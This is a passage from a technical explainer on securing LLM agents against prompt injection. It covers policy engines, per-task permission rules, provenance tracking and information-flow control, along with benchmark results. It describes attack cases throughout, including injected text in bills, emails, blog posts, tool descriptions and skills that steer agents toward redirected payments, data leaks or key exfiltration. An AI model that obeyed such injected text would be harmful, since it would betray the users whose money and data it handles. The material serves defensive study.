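The argument holds only if the model cannot influence the policy that reaches the check. Neither the rules nor the entries in the verified set may come from the model's output. Suppose the bill-paying agent also had a tool for adding suppliers to that set. The message in the bill file could then cause the agent to add the stranger's account and pay it in a second call, which the check would approve. A sponsor has to keep the supplier tool away from this agent or protect the tool with its own check.

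### Prohibitions and errors

An organisation may have hundreds of rules from several departments, and they will sometimes conflict. A policy engine is a program that evaluates such rules and combines them into one decision. Developers now use policy engines for agents, such as Cedar, an open-source language and engine that AWS developed for authorization, and Open Policy Agent, a more general engine.

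A request to Cedar has four parts: who is asking (the principal), the action, the resource it concerns, and the context, a record of other facts. When an agent calls a tool, the action is the tool and the context holds the arguments. Each rule either permits or forbids, and Cedar combines them in three steps:

1. If the request satisfies any rule that forbids it, the decision is to deny.
2. Otherwise, if it satisfies any rule that permits it, the decision is to allow.
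3. Otherwise the decision is to deny.

The third step is default deny. The first step gives prohibitions priority, so nobody can cancel one by adding a permission. For example, a security team might forbid payments above $10,000, and a purchasing department might later permit all payments to one supplier. A $12,000 payment to that supplier matches both rules, so Cedar denies it. The security team knows its limit holds without reading the purchasing department's rules or any added later.

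LangChain instead checks its file rules in the order the developer wrote them and applies the first match. If the first rule allows everything in a project folder and the second denies its subfolder of passwords, the agent can read the passwords, because the second rule never takes effect. LangChain therefore tells developers to put specific rules before broad ones. That works, but anyone who adds a rule has to consider where it goes among the others. The code editor Zed checks its agent rules by type, starting with those that always deny, then those that ask the user, and then those that always allow.

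Sometimes an engine cannot evaluate a rule, for instance because the rule refers to a field missing from a record. The safe response is to refuse the call, since the rule might have forbidden it. Cedar instead skips any rule that produces an error, which can let a forbidden call through if the rule was a prohibition. Skipping a permission is harmless because it only reduces what is allowed.

An example from Cedar's documentation shows the danger. One rule permits Jane to do anything with a certain photo, and another forbids everyone except a photo's owner from viewing it if it has the tag "Private". Kevin owns the photo and it has the tag, so Cedar denies Jane's request to view it. But if the photo's record had no field for tags, the second rule would produce an error, Cedar would skip it, and Jane could view the photo. Cedar would likewise skip a rule against sending money to accounts with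 a fraud warning if an account's record lacked the warning field.

Cedar's designers deliberately chose to skip rules that cause errors. They considered denying every request that triggered an error, but worried that a mistake in a 101st rule might make an application that worked well with 100 rules refuse everything. That worry is reasonable for a photo website, but for an agent that can move money, a day without payments is usually easier to repair than a payment to a thief. Skipping is still the only mode in the source code of Cedar 4.11.0.

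Developers can keep a rule error from letting a call through in two ways. Cedar reports which rules produced errors, so the enforcement point can refuse the call if there are any. Developers can also write a restriction as a condition of the permission, so that an error means the permission doesn't apply. Neither method helps if the engine is unreachable, so the enforcement point also has to refuse the call when it gets no answer.

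### Policy engines in use

AWS sells a service that applies Cedar to agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts traffic between an agent and its tools and evaluates each request before allowing it. Once a developer attaches a policy, the gateway applies default deny. For the bill payment, a simplified Cedar rule could be:

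```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_money", resource)
when { ["biller_account"].contains(context.input.recipient)
       && context.input.amount <= 100 };
```

This rule covers the tool, the recipient and the ceiling. It cannot prevent a second payment, because Cedar doesn't store past requests. The sponsor's system has to record past payments and either supply that record in the context or check for repeats elsewhere. A daily spending limit also requires a record of past payments, because an agent could otherwise exceed it with many small payments.

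The gateway also uses its rules for capability gating. Like Uppala's proxy, it leaves some tools off the list it gives the agent. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway omits the tools that the policy would always deny.

That article also distinguishes facts by where they come from. In one example, a bulk discount requires a premium customer and an order of at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the number of items in its tool call. AWS points out that the rule still restricts this number, because the gateway refuses any call with a value outside the permitted range.

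This works for values that the tool will act on, because the check tests the same recipient or amount that the bank would receive, even if the model wrote a false one. It works less well for facts that the call merely reports. Another of AWS's example rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but takes that date from the tool call. A manipulated agent could write last week's date on a year-old order, and the false date would satisfy the rule and go unnoticed unless the refund tool looked up the true one. The facts that the rules rely on, like the rules themselves, must therefore not come from the model.

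A policy engine enforces exactly what a rule states, including its mistakes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample policy that is meant to let a user, John, process refunds of 500 dollars or less. The rule requires an amount *below* 500, so John can't process a refund of exactly 500 dollars. This mistake is harmless, but a similar one in the other direction would pay out refunds that should have been refused.

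Software can find some of these mistakes in advance. Because Cedar has no loops, AWS can translate its rules into mathematical formulas and examine every possible request at once. The analysis detects permissions that allow everything or can never apply, and it can compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a developer changes a ban on discounts for limited-edition products so that it covers only orders above 200 items. An order for 73 items, which the old policy refused, now gets the discount, even though the added condition may make the policy look stricter. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive. It cannot determine which version the company wanted, so it would not detect John's missing 500-dollar refund.

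Developers can test a policy on real traffic before enforcing it. In the gateway's log-only mode, AWS records whether the policy would have allowed each call but blocks nothing. Developers can then see which legitimate calls the policy would refuse. The policy offers no protection until someone switches the gateway to enforcement, which an organisation may forget to do.

Open Policy Agent does similar work with rules written in the Rego language. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes a package that keeps the rules for approving tool calls in Rego files, separate from the agent's code. Security staff can then review and test the rules without reading the rest of the program. If the policy engine runs as a separate service, they can also change the rules without releasing a new version of the agent. Strata's *OPA Authorization* describes a commercial product that uses Rego to evaluate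 every tool call based on the agent's identity, the resource it requests and other signals.

In guidance published in September 2026, Rittenhouse of AWS and Johnson of the SANS Institute name both engines as ways to run default deny at scale. "The model is never the control," they write, as Help Net Security reports. They want the engine to judge each call by what it touches and what would happen if it went wrong. Calls with serious consequences should go to a person, however confident the system is, and minor ones can run unattended.

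Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend several other controls alongside this check. An automatic circuit breaker should suspend an agent that crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm the problem, and a permanent log should record every prompt, tool call and response. AWS's *Agentic security*, which introduces the guidance, adds that each agent should have its own identity and temporary credentials with narrow permissions. These credentials limit the damage if an agent bypasses the gateway, because the bank or database can still refuse the request.

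This advice agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit, but its sources are not neutral, because AWS developed Cedar, sells the gateway and employs four of the five people who wrote the guidance. The vendors explain how their engines reach a decision but report no attack success rates or utility for agents that use them. The customer also has to tell the engine which account belongs to the biller, which is the hardest part of the bill payment.

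## Who writes the rules when every task is different?

The sponsor can add the payee of a monthly bill to the allowlist by hand. But a general assistant may get a different request every few minutes, and hardly anyone wants to write a policy before each one.

A single allowlist for all tasks gives poor protection. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a tool that sends email. The agent needs the tool when its user asks it to email Alice an update. But when the user asks for a summary of unread emails, an injected instruction could make the agent use the same tool to send private messages to a stranger. A list that allows the tool for both tasks leaves the inbox unprotected during the summary, while removing the tool would stop the agent from emailing Alice.

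In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how rules fitted to one set of tasks perform on another. They built one set of rules from half of AgentDojo and another from half of AgentDyn, the newer benchmark with longer tasks. They tested both sets of rules on the remaining halves, with DeepSeek-v4-pro running the agent. The table shows utility without attacks.

| Rules | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
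|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 76.7% |
| Built on AgentDojo | 75.5% | 10.0% |
| Built on AgentDyn | 22.4% | 60.0% |

No attack succeeded when the rules and the benchmark didn't match, but the agent also completed few of its users' tasks.

People can write rules by hand, software can compile them from a company's existing policy, or a model can derive them from the user's request. Handwritten rules suit restrictions that hold for every task, such as a ban on reading stored passwords, but are less practical for details that change with each request.

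### Rules compiled from a written policy

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a company's written policy into checks on tool calls. A model proposes rules for each clause, but it can only combine the agent's tools with conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared, such as whether a ticket is basic economy. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that most runs produced. Ordinary code then enforces the rules without calling a model. The code takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims, so it won't treat a transfer as approved just because the agent repeats an injected claim that the user approved it.

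Before the rules take effect, the compiler checks for ones that cannot work. One clause in a retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so the agent could never have used any of them. For an airline, the model produced a rule that would have required the customer's approval to look up a flight's status. The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for structural defects like these. In a separate extraction with all the compiler's checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

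The compiler detects these defects by comparing the rules with the tools' specifications, so it can miss a rule that works but means the wrong thing. A telecom policy required agents to confirm that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the model's rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

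They tested the finished rules on τ²-bench, a customer service simulation with its own written policies. The share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer, with no significant loss of completed tasks. They counted violations using a separate set of handwritten rules, so these figures cover only the clauses in that set.

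AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each environment. They revised the banking policy once, after it blocked legitimate work in runs without attacks. It compiled into three rules, one of which allows payments only to people the user has named or who appear in the account's history. The attack success rate in banking fell from 46.5% to zero across 288 trials. In eight of those trials, though, the agent diverted an injected payment to somebody already in the account's history. The rules allow such payments, and the benchmark doesn't count them as successful attacks.

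The banking rules also refuse a legitimate payment when the biller's account number appears only in the bill file. A fixed rule that checks whom the user has named fails when the request refers to a document instead. With fixed rules, utility without attacks fell only from 79.2% to 70.8% in banking, but from 90.5% to 14.3% in the Slack environment, where ordinary tasks often involve names and addresses the agent finds by reading.

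### How Progent derives a policy from the request

Progent, the tool-call check that Shi and colleagues built, creates a new policy for each task. A policy is a list of rules of this form:

```
E t when { conditions }, fallback f
```

Here *E* is either "allow" or "forbid", and *t* is the name of a tool. The conditions test the call's arguments. They can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match text against a pattern. The fallback *f* determines what happens after a refusal: Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message to the model. Shi and colleagues used error messages in their tests, so the agent could carry on with the rest of its task. For the 100-dollar bill, a rule could be:

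```
allow send_money when { recipient == "biller_account" and amount <= 100 }
```

Like Cedar, Progent gives prohibitions priority and refuses any call that no rule allows. People can add general rules that apply to every task. Progent checks these before the task's own policy, so a model cannot allow a call that the general rules forbid.

A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the definitions of the available tools. At that point it has not read any emails, files or web pages. The agent then starts work, and Progent reconsiders the policy after each tool call:

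1. A model decides whether the call could make a policy change necessary. It receives the request, the tool definitions and the call, but not the result, so injected text in the result cannot affect this decision.
2. If a change may be necessary, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy, *P′*.
3. A solver compares *P′* with the current policy, *P*.

The solver is a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The solver tests whether *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that the old policy *P* already allowed every call that the new policy *P′* allows.

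It performs this test separately for each tool. Let Φ<sub>P</sub>(*v*) be true when the argument values *v* satisfy at least one "allow" rule in *P* for that tool and no "forbid" rule. The solver must show that Φ<sub>P′</sub>(*v*) implies Φ<sub>P</sub>(*v*) for all *v*. The test fails if *P′* allows any set of values that *P* refuses.

If the new policy passes for every tool, Shi and colleagues call it a narrowing, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. A policy can remove many permissions and still be an expansion. For example, replacing permission to pay one account with permission to pay another is an expansion because it allows a call that the old policy refused.

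Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "monotonic confinement". Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow. This holds whatever the model has read, because the solver determines which changes need approval.

### A to-do list and a Slack message

In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The request doesn't say what those tasks are, so the first policy allows only a search for emails with that sender and subject.

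| Agent's call | Result | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the email | A list that asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Expansion: adds tools for reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages |
| Look up the Slack details | The user's own Slack name | Narrowing: Slack messages may go only to that name |
| Read the 20 most recent emails | The emails, including an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider | No change |
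| Email the inbox to the outsider | An error, because no rule allows sending email | No change |
| Send the summary to the user on Slack | Slack delivers the message | Task ends |

The policy can stay unchanged after the third call in two ways. The model that proposes updates may recognise the injection and propose no change. If the injection leads it to propose adding the email tool, the solver reports an expansion, and whoever handles approvals can refuse it.

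The first expansion also needs approval, and the agent can't finish without it. The solver cannot distinguish this expansion from the malicious one, since in both cases an email has led a model to request more tools. To tell them apart, an approver has to know that the user told the agent to follow Alice's list but not the other email, and has to notice which email prompted the request.

### What Progent's results measure

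Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten agent scenarios, the attack success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. They report that utility held up on both benchmarks. According to Yu and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper reported a loss of utility of about three percentage points on AgentDojo.

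These runs approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user who accepts every request, and the low attack rates are impressive for that case. But the runs do not test the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval, because the policy grows whenever the model proposes an expansion, regardless of the solver's answer. The 1.0% attack rate mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies, including when it had just read an injection.

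With the first policy and no updates, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%, so most of the improvement came from rules written before the agent had read anything. A setting that accepted every narrowing of the policy and refused every expansion had the lowest attack rate of the automatic options, slightly below that of automatic approval. This setting does make use of the guarantee, but an agent under it could never post Alice's summary to Slack.

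Human review brought the rate to 0%. The reviewer examined the first policy and every expansion, and could remove rules from either. Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any attempt to add a malicious address. The 0% therefore shows what Progent can do with a reviewer who makes no serious mistakes, but not how it would perform with ordinary users.

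Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, which suggests that a reviewer would have little to do. The share was low partly because a handwritten general policy already allowed non-sensitive tools for reading. In the to-do example, this policy might have covered two of the three tools in the first expansion, since they only read information. Without it, more updates would probably need approval. The 6% is also a share of updates, not of tasks, and one long task can produce many updates.

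Shi and colleagues also tried injections aimed at the policy itself, such as text telling the model to allow all tools. These raised the attack success rate only marginally, even with automatic approval. When they had other models write the policies, the rate stayed below 5%. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that need only permitted calls.

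The ASB runs had no handwritten general policy. Most of the successful attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell them apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the attack success rate fell to zero. A model can't supply that knowledge if it is in neither the request nor the tool definitions.

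### What the guarantee leaves open

Monotonic confinement limits how a policy grows after the start, so it does not protect against a first policy that is too broad. In the bill payment, the user's request contains no account number, so the first policy must either forbid the payment or leave the recipient open. If it leaves the recipient open, the policy already allows a payment to the stranger's account and does not need to grow.

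A later update might restrict the recipient, but the model that writes it has read both the bill and the stranger's message. If it picks the stranger's account, the new policy allows payments only to that account. Because this narrows the policy, Progent would adopt it without anyone's approval. The solver can verify that the new policy allows only calls the old one already allowed, but it can't determine which account belongs to the biller.

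Yu and colleagues found failures of this kind when they ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They used gemma-4-26B, which is much smaller than the leading companies' models, both to run the agent and to write Progent's policies.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
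| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Sixteen attacks succeeded against Progent, and twelve occurred in two user tasks. One task was to pay a bill stored in a named file, and the other was to pay a bill the same way as the month before. The remaining four occurred in refund tasks. None of these requests contained the recipient's account number, so a policy based on the request could not specify it.

Yu and colleagues work for a company and were testing a competitor to their own system. With only 16 user tasks, the difference between the two systems in utility without attacks is not statistically significant. The concentration of failures in requests without an account number is more convincing than the totals, because it is expected from Progent's design. NOMOS did not solve the problem in the bill-file task either. It stopped the attacks by refusing every payment to an account that appeared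 only in the file, including the biller's.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests can also produce policies that are too wide. "Take care of my bills" might refer to one overdue invoice or to everything in the folder. If the model writes a policy for the wider reading, Progent will enforce that policy as written.

An approver can make the same sort of mistake later. Once someone approves an expansion, the wider policy becomes the baseline for every later comparison. If a user mistakenly allows the agent to email anyone, that permission counts as legitimate for the rest of the task unless a later update removes it, which the guarantee doesn't require.

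### Fixing the rules before the agent starts

If a model can revise the policy during a task, whatever the agent has read can influence the rules. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *CLAWGUARD* by having a model derive the task's rules before the first tool call. The user can then edit the rules and must confirm them. They built ClawGuard for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own machine.

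ClawGuard keeps lists of permitted and forbidden entries for each of three categories, which are network destinations, file paths, and tools or shell commands. It refuses a call that matches a forbidden entry, runs a call if everything the call touches is permitted, and refers all other calls to the user. The operator can also set baseline prohibitions, such as a ban on reading stored login keys, which neither the model nor the user can override.

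In one example, the user asks an agent to summarize three blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The rules derived from this request allow access to the blog's address and the folder but forbid shell commands. One of the posts contains an injected command to send the user's private login key to an outside server. The resulting call breaks two rules because it runs a shell command and reads a forbidden file.

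Tasks often turn out to need something the rules don't cover. Zhao and colleagues measured how much utility agents lose as a result, using five models on three benchmarks of web, operating-system and coding tasks. On average, the agents kept 87.4% of their original utility when the researchers refused every request for approval, and 95.1% when they allowed up to three approvals per task. The loss without approvals ranged from 8.1% for GPT-5.4 to 21.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Zhao and colleagues think stronger models write more precise rules.

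With ClawGuard, no attack succeeded in the researchers' adaptation of AgentDojo, but the undefended models already stopped at least 95.9% of the attacks. The researchers learned more from attacks hidden in tool descriptions or in skills, which are packages of instructions that users install to extend an agent. The table shows the share of attacks prevented, averaged over the five models.

| Benchmark | Where the attack is hidden | No defence | ClawGuard |
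|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | Skills | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| MCPTox | MCP tools | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench | MCP tools | 75.9% | 94.2% |

The derived rules account for only part of these gains, because ClawGuard also removes secrets from tool calls and has a model inspect each new skill. GPT-5.4 judged whether the attacks had succeeded, so the figures also depend on its accuracy. Six attacks in SkillInject worked against GPT-5.4 even with ClawGuard. They needed no suspicious tool call because they changed how the agent did its job, for instance with instructions to give certain websites a high score without reviewing them.

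ActGov gives the model a smaller role during the task. Before deployment, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft rules over ten rounds, using tool specifications, ordinary tasks and examples of successful attacks. A solver searched each draft for any case where the rules would violate a stated safety requirement. After people reviewed the rules, Zhang and colleagues froze them.

When the agent proposes a call, a model fills in some fields of a fixed record, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted source. Ordinary code fills in the rest and applies the rules to the whole record. Injected text might still lead the model to enter a wrong value, but it can't add or change a rule.

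On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ActGov with any of the four models tested. On AgentDyn, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without a defence. Zhang and colleagues also tested Progent. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDyn, the agent completed 60.0% of attack-free tasks under ActGov and 21.7% under Progent. On AgentDojo, it completed more attack-free tasks under Progent (81.6%, compared with 75.5% under ActGov), but 0.8% of attacks succeeded against Progent.

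The comparison gives ActGov an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues built its rules from the other half of the same benchmark. With rules built from a different benchmark, ActGov's utility on AgentDyn was 10.0%, less than half of Progent's. Progent writes new policies for each request, so it needs no examples of similar tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested AgentDyn without human review, using rules drafted by three different models. The attack success rate stayed at or below 0.7% for all three, but utility without attacks ranged from 28.3% to 53.3%. In this test, using a less suitable model to write the rules mainly reduced how much legitimate work the agent completed.

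### Should a model write rules at all?

One could object that no rule should come from a model. Persuasive text can't change the result of the check itself, but it might influence the model that writes the rules, and deterministic code would then enforce the wrong rule every time. For the same reason, the model must not be able to edit ScopeGate's verified set of payees. Yu and colleagues found some evidence for this objection. Their model wrote rules that locked out every customer, even though it was working from a genuine company document and nobody was attacking it. They still use a model to draft rules, but they consider such rules unsafe to enforce without further checks.

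Shi and colleagues reply that the model writing Progent's first policy receives only trusted content. It may misunderstand the user's request, but an attacker can't steer it because its input doesn't include the attacker's text. An attacker who could steer it would look for the most damaging mistake available, while an ordinary misreading will only occasionally be useful to an attacker. The attack success rate with the first policy alone was 2.5%, which suggests that GPT-4o's ordinary mistakes left few openings in AgentDojo.

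This defence depends on the request and the tool definitions containing no text from an attacker. A user who pastes a suspicious email into the request gives the attacker's text to the model that writes the rules. A tool's supplier can also hide instructions in the tool's description, an attack that Zhao and colleagues tested. Progent's model reads tool definitions before it writes the first policy. A sponsor who relies on this defence has to vet the tools first.

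The reply doesn't apply to updates, because the model that writes them may have read the attacker's text. The solver and the approver provide the protection for updates, and that protection covers only expansions.

If model-written rules were completely banned, an assistant that takes any request would need either a person to write rules for each request or a single list of permissions broad enough for all of them. With a single list, the agent could send email even during tasks that only require reading. Model-written rules that only remove permissions from that list cannot make it less secure, although they can block legitimate work. The case for letting a model write rules is therefore strongest when people have set the outer limits and the model can only tighten them.

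Model-written rules are least useful for the account number, which is the value that matters most in the bill payment. From the request alone, a model can tell that the user wants to pay one bill from one file, so it can rule out a second payment or an email to an outsider. But it cannot fill in the account number without opening the file, and then it will also read the stranger's message.

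## How can a check trace an action back to the user's authority?

A rule written from the user's request can't contain an account number that appears only in the bill. But a check can still enforce the request if it keeps a record, called provenance, of where the number in the payment call came from.

Provenance matters most when an attack uses the same tool as the user's task but changes the recipient. Li and colleagues counted such attacks in the first version of AgentDojo by comparing the tool calls needed for each user task and each injection task. In 524 of the 629 pairs, the attacker needs a tool that the user's task doesn't. In 85, the attacker needs only the same tools, with a different recipient, file path or other sensitive argument, and nearly half of these are in banking. The other 20 pairs fit neither group. Li and colleagues also tested a defence in which the model picks the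 tools it needs at the start and loses access to the rest. It did noticeably worse against attacks that reuse the user's tools, because a bill-paying agent, for example, has to keep its payment tool.

### Trusted and untrusted sources

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the general method. The system labels every piece of data the agent receives, applies the same labels to anything derived from that data, and checks them before each tool call.

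AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, refuses a tool call if the value of a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment, appears only in untrusted content. The policy's writer lists each tool's sensitive arguments and marks the user's request and certain fields from the organisation's own applications as trusted, and free text from tools as untrusted. AgentCap then records which values each source contained. If the user's request names an account and an email repeats it, the payment can go ahead, because one trusted source is enough.

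The difficult part is carrying the labels through a language model. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, point out that everything in a model's input can affect its output to some extent. Measuring how much each input affects the output usually requires access to the model's internals, which most suppliers don't provide.

Developers have two ways around this. They can compare the argument with the text of each source and treat an exact match as its origin. This works well for account numbers and email addresses, but less well for values the model has to work out, such as the date of "next Friday". Alternatively, they can assume that everything the model has read influenced everything it writes afterwards. That assumption is safe, but a single untrusted email makes every later call untrusted. AgentCap and ToolFence, a system by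 Li and colleagues, rely on the first approach, and Microsoft's FIDES starts from the second.

### How ToolFence grants permissions

ToolFence uses a separate model to turn the user's request into a list of permissions before the agent reads any outside content. This model receives only the request and a reviewed, operator-controlled list of tools. The agent may also read third-party tool descriptions, but this model doesn't, so a hostile description can't create a permission.

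Each permission names a tool, the number of times the agent may use it, and a binding for each argument. An *attested* argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record fixed beforehand. A *derived* argument must appear in the output of a named source that the agent has read during the current session. A *free* argument can have any value, because it carries no authority. For the bill payment, the permission could be:

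```
send_money, one use
    recipient: derived from the contents of the bill file
    amount:    attested, 100
```

ToolFence takes the tool's type of effect, such as reading data or moving money, from the reviewed list and overwrites whatever the model wrote, so the model can't widen a permission by mislabelling the tool.

Ordinary code then checks every call. Li and colleagues describe the check as a guarded coloured Petri net, a model of a process in which tokens carrying data determine which steps can happen next. The state at any moment is

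*μ* = (*s*, Γ, *D*)

where *s* is the stage the task has reached, Γ is the collection of permission tokens, and *D* is the evidence, meaning everything the tools have returned. A call *c* may run under a permission *γ* only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The task has reached the stage for which *γ* is valid.
2. The tool and its effect match *γ*.
3. Every argument of *c* satisfies its binding, given the evidence in *D*.
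4. *γ* has at least one use left.

Tool results go into *D*, never into Γ. They can supply a value for a derived argument, but they can't create a permission, whatever text they contain. If the stranger's message arrives in an email, its account number goes into *D* as output from the email tool. A payment to that account fails the third condition because the number didn't come from the bill file.

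ToolFence reserves the permission's single use before the payment tool runs. If the payment succeeds, the permission is used up and the agent can't pay twice. If the tool confirms that no payment was made, the agent gets the use back. If the outcome is unclear, for instance because the response was lost, the use stays reserved until someone finds out whether the payment went through.

### When a permission is missing

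The first list may omit a step the task turns out to need, such as searching the drive for a file the user wants attached to an email. ToolFence refuses the search but records it as a proposal, and a model separate from the agent reviews the proposal.

For a new type of permission, the reviewer receives the user's request, the tool, its effect, and the required source of each sensitive argument, but not the argument values. It is instructed to refuse if the permission would let the agent invent a sensitive value. If the reviewer approves, the agent has to propose the call again, and the ordinary check then applies to the actual values. ToolFence can reuse the approved type in later sessions, but not the values.

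Text written by an attacker can still reach ToolFence's review. ToolFence also has a reviewer for individual calls, which examines the values and may receive up to 400 characters from the source of each one. An attacker may have written that passage. The reviewer is instructed to refuse when in doubt, but a model can misapply that instruction.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. The table gives the results for agents running on Qwen3-max.

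| Benchmark | Attacks | Attack success rate, no defence | With ToolFence | Utility without attacks, no defence | With ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Injections in tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB | Injections and poisoned memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Injections spread over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

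Utility on AgentDojo fell by only 2.0 percentage points. Over 200 runs, the average time rose from 6.31 to 10.3 seconds, or 1.63 times the original. CaMeL, an earlier system that turns the request into a program and tracks where values come from as the program runs, took 12.95 times the original time.

The rate on AgentLAB may be high because an attacker there splits the injection among several records, making the harmful step look like something the task requires. Li and colleagues say the reviewer may then approve too broad a permission. The rule that tool results never create permissions still holds formally, but the results influence what the agent requests, and a model decides whether to approve the request.

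In tests on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, removing the checks on argument bindings raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the review of missing permissions hardly changed that rate but lowered utility under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence. Without that review the list of permissions was fixed, which evidently blocked too much legitimate work.

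In another test, Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorized calls and 227 legitimate ones. The full check allowed every legitimate call and only five unauthorized ones. However, most of the unauthorized calls did not involve a changed recipient. The stage condition and the limit on uses stopped 113 calls each, and Li and colleagues had added violations of these two types to the set. Checking the tool stopped 31 calls and checking the source of the arguments stopped 23, so the test provides much less evidence for the source check than the total suggests.

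### FIDES and labels for a whole conversation

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that doesn't depend on matching values. Information-flow control is an older branch of computer security that restricts where data may go and what it may affect. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two complementary forms, confidentiality rules that keep sensitive data away from people who aren't allowed to read it and integrity rules that keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy input.

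FIDES gives all data one label of each type. When it combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and only people who may read both may read the result. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that answers Alex's email. One message, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who wants to know them. A reply based on both messages has the readers

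{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the assistant may not send it to Marco by itself. There is no attacker here, only a helpful model that might disclose too much.

Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules:

1. An action with consequences may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
2. Data with permitted readers *S* may go to a group of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*.

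The first rule prevents an injection from causing the action. The second doesn't, but it limits what a successful injection can leak.

The first rule is very restrictive for an ordinary agent. Once the agent reads an untrusted email, its whole conversation becomes untrusted, and it can no longer send messages or make payments. FIDES avoids this by storing each untrusted result in a variable and giving the model that plans the task only the variable's name.

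Suppose a user wants an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planning model fetches the emails as a variable and asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarize them. The summary goes into another variable, which the planning model sends to the colleague without reading it. Text in the emails can't change the recipient or add another tool call, but it can still spoil the summary, for example by telling the second model to leave it empty. To allow this kind of message, a developer has to relax the first rule so that the message text may come from an untrusted source but the recipient may not.

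Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, which excludes attacks that AgentDojo wrongly scored as successful, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted results reduced this to 21. Those attacks still succeeded because the planning model could open a variable. With the rules enforced, no attack succeeded. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed without attacks.

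| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss comes from GPT-4o's difficulty in using variables, which newer models should handle better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But many banking tasks fail because the rules work as intended, so a better model won't fix them.

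The zero result also depends on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. No attack in the benchmark could therefore reach FIDES through a trusted field. An organisation has to label its data without knowing where attackers will write, and a field wrongly labelled as trusted would let an injection through.

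Microsoft (2026) includes FIDES as an experimental feature in Agent Framework, its library for building agents, and has worked with GitHub on experimental support in the coding agent Copilot CLI. The GitHub server that supplies data to agents can now label material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. These coarse labels are easy to apply, but text that an employee copied from outside into a private repository would be labeled as trusted.

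### Prompt Flow Integrity asks the user

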